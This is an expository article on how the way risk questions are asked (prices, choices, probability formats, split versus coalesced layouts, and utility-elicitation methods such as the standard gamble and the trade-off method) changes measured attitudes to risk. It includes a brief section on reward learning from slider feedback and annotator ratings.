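If people overweight small probabilities, they should need only a tiny chance of $18 to match a sure dollar. In an experiment with 302 people, Shubatt and Yang found the reverse. When people stated the sure sum that a gamble was worth to them (a certainty equivalent), they showed the usual pattern of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. Compared with these answers, the chances of winning that they judged equal to a sure sum (probability equivalents) implied that people underweight small probabilities and overweight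 large ones. A drift toward the middle of the scale produces both results, because it raises the stated value of a small chance in the first format and the stated chance that matches a small sum in the second. People also appear impatient over short delays when they price future payments, and this pattern reversed in the same way.

### Could the disagreement be ordinary noise?

O'Donoghue and colleagues question whether a gap between choices and prices shows bias. The share of people who choose the safer option can differ from the share who put a higher price on it, even if everyone's preferences are stable and neither method is biased, if one method is noisier than the other. Researchers usually treat any such difference as a sign that preferences are unstable or that one method is biased.

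In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 prefer the safer option. They always choose it, but their prices are so noisy that they price it higher only 55% of the time. The other 40 prefer the riskier option, which they choose 60% of the time and price higher 95% of the time.

- Choosing the safer option: 60 + 0.40 × 40 = 76 people
- Pricing the safer option higher: 0.55 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 35 people

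A large majority choose the safer option and a large majority price the riskier one higher, even though each person's answers match their own preference more often than not in both formats. If noise can vary freely between people, this kind of mixture of people can produce a gap of up to 50 percentage points between the share who choose the safer option and the share who price it higher.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied the argument to 323 earlier experiments and 424 more that they built from McGranaghan and colleagues' data. In roughly 70 to 80% of them, people looked more cautious in their choices than in their prices. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the ones they built were clearly incompatible with stable preferences.

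The test is lenient largely because it uses only two percentages from each experiment. The McGranaghan data also link each person's choices to the prices that person gave. When the researchers used those links and assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of questions. The gap no longer ran consistently in the direction that the literature had led people to expect, because choices were more cautious in about half of the groups and prices were more cautious in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, and prices tended to be more cautious when the lottery had three outcomes.

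A rejection on this test could mean that preferences changed between formats, or that the researchers were wrong to assume symmetric noise. An experiment in Shubatt and Yang (2026), *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, is relevant here because it compares four formats within the same people. The 252 participants valued pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs. In one pair, the riskier lottery gave a 2% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $3. In another, the riskier lottery gave an 18% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $27. The table shows which lottery most people's answers favoured in each format.

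| What people stated | Riskier lottery: 2% or 4% chance of $30 | Riskier lottery: 16% or 18% chance of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| A prize with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| A prize with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A chance of $40 | Safer | Safer |

Each format gave a different pattern, so a researcher could have reported almost any attitude to risk by choosing the format. The simplest kind of random error can't explain individuals' answers. If a person is right more often than wrong in each of two formats, and her errors in the two are independent, her answers will disagree at most half the time. For the 2% chance of $30, 66% of people ranked the lotteries differently when they stated a prize with a 20% chance than when they stated a chance of $30. The figure was 73% when the two formats were a prize with a 50% chance and a chance of $40. The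 researchers tested twelve comparisons, and the rate of disagreement was significantly above half in six of them.

These results mean that either preferences depend on the format or the errors are biased. Shubatt and Yang's model generates all four patterns from a single set of preferences, which favours the second explanation. But the experiment can't prove that preferences stay the same across formats, because that is one of its assumptions.

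### Comparing two prices instead of reading one

Biased prices can still be useful, because if two prices contain the same bias, it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one from the other. Shubatt and Yang therefore recommend designing questions to compare valuations whose trade-offs are equally difficult, rather than relying on the level of a single valuation.

Much standard practice fails this test. A researcher who estimates someone's risk aversion from a set of certainty equivalents is using their levels, and the levels drift by different amounts for small and large chances. The paired valuations that McGranaghan and colleagues used to study the common-ratio effect pass it. Their method asks for two amounts, as in this example:

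- What sure amount is exactly as good as an 80% chance of $30?
- What prize, with a 25% chance of winning it, is exactly as good as a 20% chance of $30?

Under expected utility theory, the two answers should be the same, because the second question only divides every chance in the first by four. Someone with the preferences Allais described would give a lower amount in the first question, because a sure payment especially appeals to her and she would need less of it.

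McGranaghan and colleagues prefer to ask people for amounts because noise in paired choices can look like a common-ratio effect. When people state amounts, random errors above and below the true figure average out, however large they are. Shubatt and Yang's model also supports using amounts, because dividing all the chances by four leaves the value-dissimilarity ratio unchanged, so any errors that don't average out should shift both amounts equally.

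The data fit that prediction. On average, people gave about the same amount in both versions, and in both they overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones. Among the leading theories of preference, expected utility with its usual curves does not easily explain why people would be bold with small chances and cautious with large ones. Probability weighting explains that but implies that the two amounts should differ. A drift that affects both questions equally explains both findings.

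Paired choices are a sound test of a theory only if errors follow the value-dissimilarity ratio instead of the logit rule. Paired valuations are sound in either case, which is a good reason for researchers to use them to test a theory. They are less useful to an interviewer who wants to know what a particular lottery is worth to a particular person, because she needs its absolute value rather than a comparison.

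### What a choice leaves out

Choices avoid the drift, but each one provides little information. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose an interviewer knows that a certainty equivalent lies between $0 and $32 and wants to find it to within a dollar. If she asks for a price, she gets a figure in one answer. If she asks for choices, she needs at least five, each of which halves the remaining range, and more if the person makes mistakes.

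A choice doesn't show how strong the preference is, either. Someone who takes a sure $36 over a lottery might value the lottery at $35 or at $5. Repeating the question helps only a little, because a person's consistency depends on both how much she prefers one option and how easily she can compare the two.

This limitation is a problem in reward learning, where a computer system uses people's answers to infer a function that scores possible behaviours. The system is often a robot, and watching two possible movements takes time, so a user will answer only a limited number of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) proposed letting the user answer with a slider. She sees two paths and moves the slider towards the one she prefers, going further the stronger her preference.

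Their model scores each path by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight that the robot has to learn. If r is the resulting reward, the position of the slider is

ψ = [r(P) − r(Q)] / β

where ψ (psi) runs from −1, a strong preference for Q, to 1, a strong preference for P. The slider stops at the ends of the scale if the difference is larger than β (beta). People differ in how readily they push a slider to the end, so the robot has to estimate β along with the weights.

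Suppose a robot is bringing someone a drink, and P is 2 minutes faster than Q but carries one more unit of risk of hitting a pan on the stove. If she chooses P, the robot learns only that two minutes matter more to her than the extra risk, which fits a wide range of weights. If she moves the slider halfway towards P, the robot learns that twice the weight on a minute, minus the weight on a unit of risk, equals half of β. In the space of possible weights, a choice rules out everything on one side of a boundary, while a slider position short of the end rules out everything except a single surface.

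Wilde and colleagues prove that, when people answer without error, the robot's worst possible mistake is never larger after slider answers than after choices on the same questions. To model real users, they add random error to the slider position, centred on the correct position and with the same spread for every question. The slider improved learning in a driving simulation, and two user studies suggested that it also does so in practice.

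The assumption about error is the weak point, given what happens to prices. Someone who finds two paths hard to compare may leave the slider at its centre. The robot would then infer that she values them almost equally, when she may have a strong preference that she hasn't yet recognised. If people hesitate in this way, the extra detail in a slider answer is least reliable on the hardest questions, and repeating the question won't correct the error. A forced choice records only which path someone picks, so the robot has less information to misinterpret.

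Ratings are further from a choice than sliders are, because the person scores each option separately instead of comparing the two. Developers of language models have asked annotators either to score each response to a prompt or to pick the better of two. In 2023 the computer scientist Hritik Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of answer and found that the order implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparison about 60% of the time. Ties can explain part of this, since two responses may easily get the same score out of seven. But some of the disagreement was systematic. Human annotators tended to give higher scores to responses that were denser in information, while they put more weight on accuracy when comparing two responses directly. Averaging more scores would reduce the random disagreement but would still favour the denser response.

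## How probabilities and payoffs are shown

An interviewer who asks people to choose between two lotteries has to decide on their notation and layout. She can show a 20% chance as a percentage, as 20 tickets out of 100, or as a slice of a pie chart. She can also divide each lottery into lines so that the parts the two lotteries share appear side by side. Experimenters have sometimes changed notation and layout together, which makes it easy to mistake an effect of the layout for an effect of the notation.

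### Where counts help

The case for counts comes mainly from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person works out how likely something is after seeing new evidence. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, that a screening test detects 80% of cases, and that it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without the disease. If a woman tests positive, the chance that she has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

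Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) showed in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that it is simpler to calculate a woman's chance of having cancer after a positive test with counts. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* tabulates the counts they used. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them (7.8%) have cancer.

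Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. They help because the 8 and the 95 come from the same 1,000 women, so the multiplication is already done. Someone given counts from separate groups, such as 800 in 1,000 women with cancer testing positive and 96 in 1,000 without it, still has to do the whole calculation using the 1% who have cancer.

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled 90 comparisons from 30 papers and found that natural frequencies improved performance on average. In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 24% of people solved the problem with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, a large improvement that still left about three quarters of people with the wrong answer. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, studied 342 college students and found that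 natural frequencies mainly helped students who were already good with numbers.

People choosing between lotteries are usually given the probabilities they need, so writing a 20% chance of $40 as 20 tickets out of 100 saves them no calculation. They find it hard to weigh the chances against the payoffs, and showing counts doesn't make that easier.

### A choice that most people get wrong

Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles*, varied notation and layout separately in four studies with 3,440 participants. Each line of a gamble shown to a participant, called a branch, gives an outcome and its probability. The coalesced layout merges branches that have the same outcome, and the split layout lists them separately.

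| Gamble | Coalesced form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| I | 90% $96, 5% $14, 5% $12 | 85% $96, 5% $96, 5% $14, 5% $12 |
| J | 85% $96, 5% $90, 10% $12 | 85% $96, 5% $90, 5% $12, 5% $12 |

Gamble I dominates gamble J. It offers a better chance of winning $96 and of winning at least $14, and at least as good a chance of reaching any other amount. In the split form, a person can check this branch by branch, because gamble I pays the same as gamble J on two branches and more on the other two.

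Birnbaum built gambles I and J from a single gamble with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. To make I, he split the 10% chance of $12 into two equal chances and raised one of the payoffs to $14. To make J, he split a small piece off the 90% chance of $96 and lowered its payoff to $90. These changes make I better than the original gamble and J worse.

Each participant made 20 choices, knowing that three people in each study would play one of their chosen gambles for prizes of up to $110. The table shows how often people chose the dominated gamble, averaged over this pair and a similar one.

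| Display | Coalesced form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| Text with decimal probabilities | 60% | 10% |
| Pie charts | 66% | 10% |
| Number of tickets out of 100 | 69% | 10% |
| List of 20 equally likely prizes | 61% | 13% |
| Chance of winning each amount or more | 83% | 16% |

Across all twelve conditions, the rates were 64% in the coalesced form and 12% in the split form. The coalesced rate was at least 50% in every notation. The last row is the most surprising, because that display supplies the sums a person needs to detect dominance. It shows that I has a 90% chance of at least $96 and J an 85% chance. Yet 83% chose the dominated gamble, compared with 62% of a randomly assigned group who read ordinary probabilities.

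One version of the prize list allowed at most ten tickets per line, which split the long $96 branch across lines in both gambles. The rate fell to 53%, the lowest for any coalesced display, although the prizes and notation were the same as in the other lists. People seem to have treated each line as a separate branch, even when they could see every ticket.

The same design settled an older question about why people sometimes choose the worse of two gambles. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman described two gambles as draws of coloured marbles. When dominance was easy to see, all 88 participants chose the better gamble, but 58% of another group chose the worse one in a version that hid it. Tversky and Kahneman thought the colours had led people to compare the wrong outcomes, but their two versions also differed in how they split the branches. When Birnbaum varied colours and splitting independently,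 people chose the dominated gamble about 74% of the time in the coalesced form, whether or not the colours matched, and about 15% of the time in the split form.

In the group that saw cumulative chances, 71% chose the dominated gamble in both pairs. Random error can't explain such a majority if people err less than half the time. Birnbaum estimated an error rate of 12% on these questions, and concluded that 92% would have chosen the dominated gamble in both pairs if there had been no random error. Most people would therefore give the same wrong answer if asked again. Shubatt and Yang's value-dissimilarity ratio can't be used to detect the problem, because it is the same for both forms.

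### How splitting changes a gamble's appeal

Prospect theory can't explain the result either. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that most people merge matching branches before they evaluate a gamble, and the later version of their theory gives a gamble the same value in both forms. Birnbaum instead proposed the transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model, in which each branch gets its own weight and people attend more to bad outcomes.

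In the version Birnbaum had fitted to earlier data, a branch with probability p starts with a weight of p^0.7. If the gamble has n branches, each branch then passes a fraction 1/(n + 1) of its starting weight to every branch with a worse outcome. The gamble's value is the weighted average of its payoffs, using the final weights.

In the coalesced form of I, the 90% chance of $96 gets only 40% of the total weight, and the two poor outcomes get the rest. In J, the $96 and $90 branches also have a combined 90% chance, but they get 63% of the weight. The model values I at $45.80 and J at $63.10, so it predicts that people will mistakenly choose J. Birnbaum published this prediction before anyone ran the experiment. In the split form, both gambles have branches of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Matching branches then get identical weights, so the model must value I, which has the better payoffs, above J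 ($53.10 against $51.40).

Pairs like I and J are rare. Birnbaum calculated that TAX predicts a choice of the dominated gamble in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 random pairs of three-branch gambles. But splitting also affects ordinary trade-offs, as two of his other questions show:

- 80% $110, 10% $44, 10% $40, or 80% $110, 10% $98, 10% $10
- 80% $98, 20% $40, or 90% $98, 10% $10

The second question lowers the shared 80% prize to $98 and takes $4 off one branch of the first gamble. Under expected utility, the second gamble should become more attractive relative to the first. Instead, support for it fell from 60–78%, depending on the display, to 28–47%. The lower prizes also let branches merge, so the second gamble has one good branch instead of two, and the first has one poor branch instead of two.

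### Savage's tickets and transparent frames

Savage had tried a change of layout on himself decades earlier. In his version of the Allais choices, he first preferred G1 to G2 and G4 to G3, then rewrote the four options as prizes on 100 numbered tickets.

| Tickets | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
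| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Both options in each pair pay the same in the last row, and without that row the two pairs are identical. Savage switched to G3 and said he had corrected an error.

Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a procedure that produces exactly one layout, the transparent frame, for any pair of lotteries:

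1. Find each outcome that both lotteries offer, and set aside the probability that they have in common.
2. Sort the remaining outcomes of each lottery from best to worst.
3. Divide the branches so that each column has the same probability in both lotteries.

The columns must also account for all the probability and leave out anything that cannot happen. For gambles I and J, the procedure sets aside an 85% chance of $96 and a 5% chance of $12, and the result is Birnbaum's split form. For a 20% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of $30, it gives this table:

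| Option | 20% | 5% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Safer | $30 | $30 | $0 |

A choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40 is the scaled-down half of a common-ratio problem. The other half is a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40. In both halves, the person has to compare $40 with $30 and $0 with $30. The transparent frame makes this similarity visible, whereas the ordinary layout encourages her to compare $40 with $30 and 20% with 25%.

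Savage's table implies that a single ticket determines the outcome of both options, so someone who picks G2 and draws ticket 1 knows she would have won $500,000 with G1. Transparent frames don't include that information. Leland and colleagues gave each option its own bag of tickets, so the draws were unrelated. The 137 students in their experiment chose between 100 pairs of lotteries, some in transparent frames and some in an ordinary compact layout, and played one of their choices for money.

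When one lottery dominated the other, students chose the worse one 2% to 3% of the time in transparent frames and 57% to 81% of the time in the compact layout. In all twelve comparisons between related pairs, their choices fitted expected utility more often in transparent frames, and nine of these differences were statistically significant. In the two common-ratio sets, about 10% of students took the riskier option when the alternative was certain. At the smallest probabilities tested, that share rose to 69% and 61% in the compact layout but only to 32% and 31% in transparent frames.

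### Is a transparent frame neutral?

For pairs like I and J, the split form is plainly better, because anyone who prefers more money to less should choose I. Trade-offs have no correct answer, so experimenters can't use one to decide which layout is better. Across the twelve such comparisons where Leland and colleagues expected a difference, students took the riskier option 30.9 percentage points more often in the compact layout. At least one of the layouts must therefore distort people's attitudes to risk.

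The Allais results suggest that transparent frames can overcorrect. Students showed the standard common-consequence pattern in all four sets of problems in the compact layout, but the reverse pattern in three of the four in transparent frames. Leland and colleagues say they know of no theory that predicts this reverse pattern. If transparent frames only removed a distraction from people who obey expected utility, students should show neither pattern when using them.

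Under TAX, a transparent frame might favour the safer option partly because of how it splits outcomes. The table above splits the safer lottery's good outcome and the riskier lottery's bad outcome into two branches each, which gives both outcomes more weight. With the fitted values used for I and J, the riskier lottery is worth $7.33 and the safer one $6.33 in the coalesced form, compared with $5.13 and $7.95 in the split form. The average payoffs are $8.00 and $7.50, so both forms distort the gap between the lotteries, and the split form distorts it more.

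The frame can also hide something a person cares about. G1 is a sure $500,000, but Savage's table shows it as three separate, equal entries. Someone who values certainty for its own sake might reasonably object to a layout that encourages her to ignore the part that makes the payoff certain. Leland and colleagues chose their rules using expected utility as the standard of good choice, and they accept that someone with a different standard might define transparency differently.

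### Conflicting evidence on the Allais patterns

Notation made little difference to Birnbaum's dominance questions, but it may matter more for the Allais patterns. In *The Format in Which Uncertainty Information Is Presented Affects Decision Biases*, Gottlieb, Weiss and Chapman (2007) gave each person four common-ratio and four common-consequence problems in each of four formats. The formats were percentages (80%), counts (16/20), 20 outcomes shown one at a time, and 20 outcomes shown all at once. Percentages weakened the common-ratio effect and strengthened the common-consequence effect.

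Two reviews agree with the experiment about the common-consequence effect but seem to disagree with it about the common-ratio effect. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 83 experiments on the common-consequence effect. The standard pattern was 13.5 percentage points more likely when the options appeared as plain probability distributions than when they appeared as counts or as compound lotteries, which have more than one stage. The same researchers' review of 143 common-ratio designs found that plain lotteries made the pattern 21 points more likely than compound ones did.

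The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a compound lottery changes the layout. In compound form, Allais's first choice could begin with an 89% chance of $1 million whichever option the person picks. Otherwise, she moves to a second stage, where she gets either $1 million or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. His other choice would replace the shared $1 million with nothing and keep the same second stage. The first stage isolates what the options share, much as the last row of Savage's table does. Two experiments by the economist John Conlisk, included in the common-consequence review, suggest how much this layout matters. In the basic version, 44% of people showed the standard pattern and 7% the reverse. In a version that broke the gambles into three steps, the figures were 11% and 17%.

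The common-consequence review uses a single variable for counts and compound lotteries, so its estimate can't separate the effect of counts from that of compound lotteries. Only eight of the 83 experiments used either format, and two of those have the same results as experiments listed as plain lotteries. These two may be duplicates, which would explain why the researchers' later count was 81. The experiments also differed in payoffs, incentives and participants, and a regression can adjust only for recorded differences.

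Gottlieb and colleagues' design is better for studying notation, because the same people answered both kinds of problem in every format. Participants gave similar percentage estimates of how likely the outcomes were whichever format they saw, so misreading the numbers is an unlikely explanation. Percentages could therefore weaken the common-ratio effect relative to counts, even though compound lotteries weaken it more. That would reconcile the findings, but experiments that change notation and layout at once can't confirm it.

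### Showing every outcome

Some displays leave out probabilities. In the Open Sampling format, which the psychologists Benjamin Hilbig and Andreas Glöckner introduced in 2011, each lottery is a 10-by-10 grid of payoffs in random order, so a 20% chance of 40 points appears as 20 squares marked 40. Hilbig and Glöckner hoped that people would get a fair impression of the lottery by scanning the grid, and they reported better choices.

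Tiede, Henninger and Kieslich (2021), in *Revisiting the Open Sampling format*, could not reproduce the improvement in any of five studies with 1,575 people. In three of the studies, they also tested a grid that grouped identical payoffs. The table shows how often people chose the lottery with the higher average payoff.

| Display | Germany, first study | United States | Germany, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
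| Percentages in a table | 66% | 63% | 79% |
| Counts in a table | 68% | 60% | – |
| Square divided by area | 68% | 66% | – |
| Grid, payoffs grouped | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| Grid, payoffs shuffled | 64% | 65% | 76% |

Replacing percentages with counts made no reliable difference, which fits Birnbaum's results. Grouping the payoffs helped, and people decided faster with grids than with tables. The grouped grid's lead over percentages was only 3 points in the second German study, where the main analysis compared the grouped grid with the shuffled grid instead.

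A higher average payoff is also a poor standard for an interviewer who wants to know someone's attitude to risk, because a cautious person who knowingly gives up some average payoff for safety would count as having chosen badly. The grouped grid may help people see what a lottery pays on average, or it may push them towards choosing the lottery with the highest average, and the results don't show which.

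### Choosing a display

Counts also introduce a bias. The psychologist Seymour Epstein and colleagues observed that people choosing between two lotteries tend to prefer the one with more ways of winning, even when its chance of winning is smaller. Dale and Rudski (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, call this the ratio bias, and psychologists also call it denominator neglect. It would be a serious problem for Allais's original common-ratio question, which compares a 1% chance with a 0.98% chance. If these are written as 1 ticket in 100 and 98 tickets in 10,000, the smaller chance has many more winning tickets. An interviewer who uses counts should therefore keep the total number of tickets the same for both options and, if she wants to compare answers, across questions.

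Giving both options the same total number of tickets doesn't determine how their branches are laid out, and most people who saw the 100-ticket version of I and J still chose J. Splitting the branches into matching columns does reveal dominance, so an interviewer should use that form to test whether someone can recognise the better option. When the options involve a trade-off, she has no similar reason to trust one form over the other. She can ask the question in both forms, several questions apart, and repeat each form to measure its error rate. If the answers differ between forms by more than those errors explain, the person's choice depends on the layout, and they can't answer the question reliably even if their answers within one form are consistent.

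## Breaking a lottery into simpler questions

A person judging a lottery has to weigh all its outcomes and chances together, however the interviewer presents it. Decision analysts call the result a holistic judgment. The interviewer can instead ask smaller questions and combine the answers with a formula, a method known as decomposition.

### Valuing a lottery with one question

Suppose an operation offers a patient a 30% chance of full recovery (A), a 50% chance of partial recovery (B) and a 20% chance of no improvement (C). The interviewer can value it in three steps:

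1. Set the utility of the best outcome, u(A), at 1 and the utility of the worst, u(C), at 0. The theory allows this because utility, like temperature, has no natural zero or unit.
2. Ask the patient what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be exactly as good as B for sure. A chance p of A has an expected utility of p, so her answer is u(B).
3. Multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results.

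If she answers 70%, the operation's expected utility is 0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.65. It should therefore be as good to her as a 65% chance of full recovery and a 35% chance of no improvement. The same answer can be used to value any other treatment with these three outcomes. One with chances of 10%, 85% and 5% has an expected utility of 0.695, so she should prefer it to the operation.

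An error in u(B) affects the result only in proportion to B's probability. If the patient's answer is too high by 0.1, the operation's value is too high by 0.05. The interviewer can also work out how large an error would change the ranking. The second treatment stays ahead as long as u(B) is above 0.57, so she doesn't need to know whether u(B) is 0.65 or 0.75.

With more outcomes there are more answers to get wrong, but random errors partly cancel. Suppose a lottery has three intermediate outcomes with a 20% chance each, and the three answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of about 0.035. If all three answers are too high by 0.1, the errors don't cancel, and the total is too high by 0.06. Decomposition therefore works better when errors are random than when a bias affects every answer.

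### The standard gamble and certainty

Medical researchers call the question in step 2 a standard gamble. The patient's answer is a probability equivalent. Each question is simple because the patient considers only three outcomes and one unknown probability. But the choice is always between a sure outcome and a risky one, and many people give extra weight to certainty.

Suppose the patient's true utility for partial recovery is 0.70, but she treats every uncertain chance as a fifth smaller than it is. She needs a chance p such that 0.8p = 0.70, so she answers 87.5%. The interviewer then values the operation at 0.74 instead of 0.65.

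Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) devised a test that this kind of distortion should not affect, in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*. If someone says that $40 is exactly as good as a 50% chance of $100, she should answer 50% when asked later what chance of $100 is as good as $40. A person who misjudges a 50% chance should still pass, since she misjudges it the same way both times. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) cites this study as evidence that asking for a sure amount and asking for a chance give systematically different utilities. It suggests that people who have to answer with a probability pay more attention to probabilities, and so dislike the risk more.

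### Lottery equivalents

*Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) removed the sure outcome from the question. The patient now compares a 50% chance of partial recovery with some chance of full recovery, and both gambles otherwise bring no improvement. If the patient finds a 35% chance of full recovery equally good, then 0.50 × u(B) = 0.35, so u(B) is again 0.70.

The patient who shrinks every uncertain chance by a fifth now shrinks both sides, so the distortion cancels and she gives the correct answer of 35%. It would not cancel fully if she shrank a 35% chance by a larger fraction than a 50% chance. Wakker and Deneffe therefore say the method reduces the effect of distorted probabilities but does not remove it. The method is also unlikely to remove the pull towards the centre of the scale, because under Shubatt and Yang's model, halving both chances leaves the comparison just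 as hard.

The method also magnifies errors, because the interviewer divides the answer by 0.50. An error of 0.1 in the answer moves u(B) by 0.2 and the operation's value by 0.1, twice as much as with the standard gamble. Lottery equivalents are a good choice if certainty badly distorts a person's answers, but a poor one if her answers are mostly noisy.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe found a way to measure utility without using the value of any probability. In one of their experiments, participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. With the first disease, they would live 5 years after the common operation and 2 years after the new one. With the second, they would live 6 years after the common operation and Y years after the new one. Participants stated the value of Y that made the two operations equally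 good to them.

Suppose someone answers 11. The interviewer replaces the 6 with 11 and asks again, and this time the answer is 17. In both questions, the extra years under the second disease exactly make up for losing 3 years under the first. Going from 6 to 11 years must therefore add as much utility as going from 11 to 17. If s is the weight the person gives to the second disease and t the weight she gives to the first,

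s[u(11) − u(6)] = t[u(5) − u(2)] = s[u(17) − u(11)].

The weight s cancels, whether or not it equals the true probability. Participants could answer without knowing the exact chance of either disease, and the interviewer doesn't need to know what they assumed. The weights have to stay the same across questions. In the later version of prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on whether it is the better or worse outcome in its gamble, so the interviewer must also keep the ranking of the outcomes the same throughout.

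Wakker and Deneffe used each person's trade-off answers to find three outcomes with utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for that person. They then asked standard-gamble questions about the same outcomes. Under expected utility, the answers should have been 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Utility from trade-offs | Average years of life | Standard gamble, years of life | Standard gamble, money |
|---|---|---|---|
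| 0.25 | 11.3 | 54% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 70% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 88% | 79% |

All six averages were too high. A pull towards the centre can't fully explain this, because it would have lowered the answers in the last row. The scale for years of life ran from 6 years to an upper limit that averaged 31.5. An operation offering a 30% chance of 31.5 years, a 50% chance of 17 years and a 20% chance of 6 years has a value of 0.65 based on the average standard-gamble answer, but 0.55 based on the trade-off answers.

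The comparison is suggestive, but only 20 people answered the standard gambles about life, and only 35 answered those about money. All the choices were imaginary, everyone did the trade-off questions first, and the study had no independent measure of anyone's true utility. Some participants may also have used a shortcut, since 16 of 81 added the same amount at every step. That is correct for someone who values each extra year equally, but it is also the easiest way to fill in the answers. If people did it for that reason, their trade-off utilities would look less cautious than they are.

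### When each question builds on the last answer

In the trade-off method, each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors carry forward. If the errors are independent and of similar size, and each carries over unchanged, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of answers. Wakker and Deneffe calculate that the ninth answer will have three times the error of the first.

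Errors can also grow as they carry over from one question to the next. Suppose a person's utility for money is the square root of the amount, and her correct answers run from $25 to $100 to $225, each adding 5 units of utility. If she says $101 instead of $100, the correct answer to the next question becomes about $226.50. The $1 error grows to $1.50 because each dollar adds less utility at higher amounts.

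A common way of using certainty equivalents has the same weakness. The interviewer finds the sure amount that the person values as much as a 50% chance of the top prize, and gives it a utility of 0.50. She then asks about a 50% chance of that amount to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and so on. If the person treats a 50% chance like a 40% chance, the amounts she marks as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125 have true utilities of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.064. Her first figure is a quarter too high, and her third is almost double the true value. McCord and de Neufville listed this chaining among the faults of standard methods, along with results that depend on the probabilities used and ranges that shift from question to question.

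Standard gambles and lottery equivalents avoid chaining if the interviewer compares every outcome with the same best and worst outcomes. A mistaken answer about partial recovery, for example, then affects only the value of partial recovery.

An interviewer who uses trade-offs can check the chain by asking questions that span two steps. In the disease example, she could adjust the gap under the first disease until an increase from 6 to 17 years exactly makes up for it. The same gap should then take the person from 11 years to the value two steps further along the chain. If it doesn't, Wakker and Deneffe would show the person the inconsistency and ask them to resolve it. These checks add questions to a method that already needs one more answer than the others to measure the same number of utilities.

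### What the formula assumes

Better questions improve the utilities, but the interviewer still has to put them back together. MIT OCW's *Introduction to Utility*, from a course on decision analysis, presents step 3 above as a result of accepting the axioms of expected utility. For the operation, that step combines three assumptions:

- **Compound independence.** The patient considers partial recovery exactly as good as a 70% chance of A with C otherwise, so the interviewer can put that gamble in its place. The operation becomes a lottery with two stages.
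- **Reduction.** The patient cares only about the overall chances, so the interviewer can multiply through the stages. The operation now has a 30% and a 35% chance of A, and a 15% and a 20% chance of C.
- **Coalescing.** Merging branches with the same outcome makes no difference, which leaves a 65% chance of A and a 35% chance of C.

Together, the three assumptions imply the ordinary independence axiom, so the formula can't reproduce the preferences that Allais described. In his common-consequence choices, the best outcome is $5 million, the worst is nothing, and the only one in between is $1 million. Let v be the chance of $5 million that a person considers exactly as good as a sure million. The formula gives these values:

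| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certainty | v | 0.10 + 0.89v | 0.11v − 0.10 |
| Without certainty | 0.11v | 0.10 | 0.11v − 0.10 |

The difference is the same in both pairs. If v is above 10/11, or about 91%, the formula ranks the safer option first in both. If v is lower, it ranks the riskier option first in both. If someone prefers the sure million in one pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other, the formula contradicts at least one of her preferences, whatever answer she gives. At exactly 10/11, it contradicts both, because it rates the options in each pair equally.

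The contradiction would arise even if she answered the standard gamble perfectly, so the interviewer can't attribute it to error. Whether she should give up one of her preferences depends on whether rationality requires independence, which is disputed.

### Testing the assumptions one at a time

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiment included a two-stage version of the common-ratio problem. The game had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Otherwise, people reached a second stage, where they got either a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000. They had to choose between these before the game began.

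The overall chances were the same as in the ordinary scaled-down choice, where 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. But in the two-stage version, 78% chose the 3,000, almost the same share as when there was no first stage. People seemed to ignore the stage that both options shared. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect.

Adding the first stage hardly changed anyone's choice, which supports compound independence. The inconsistency must therefore arise when the two stages are combined into one. But combining them involves both multiplying the probabilities and merging the branches, and Kahneman and Tversky's versions didn't test these steps separately.

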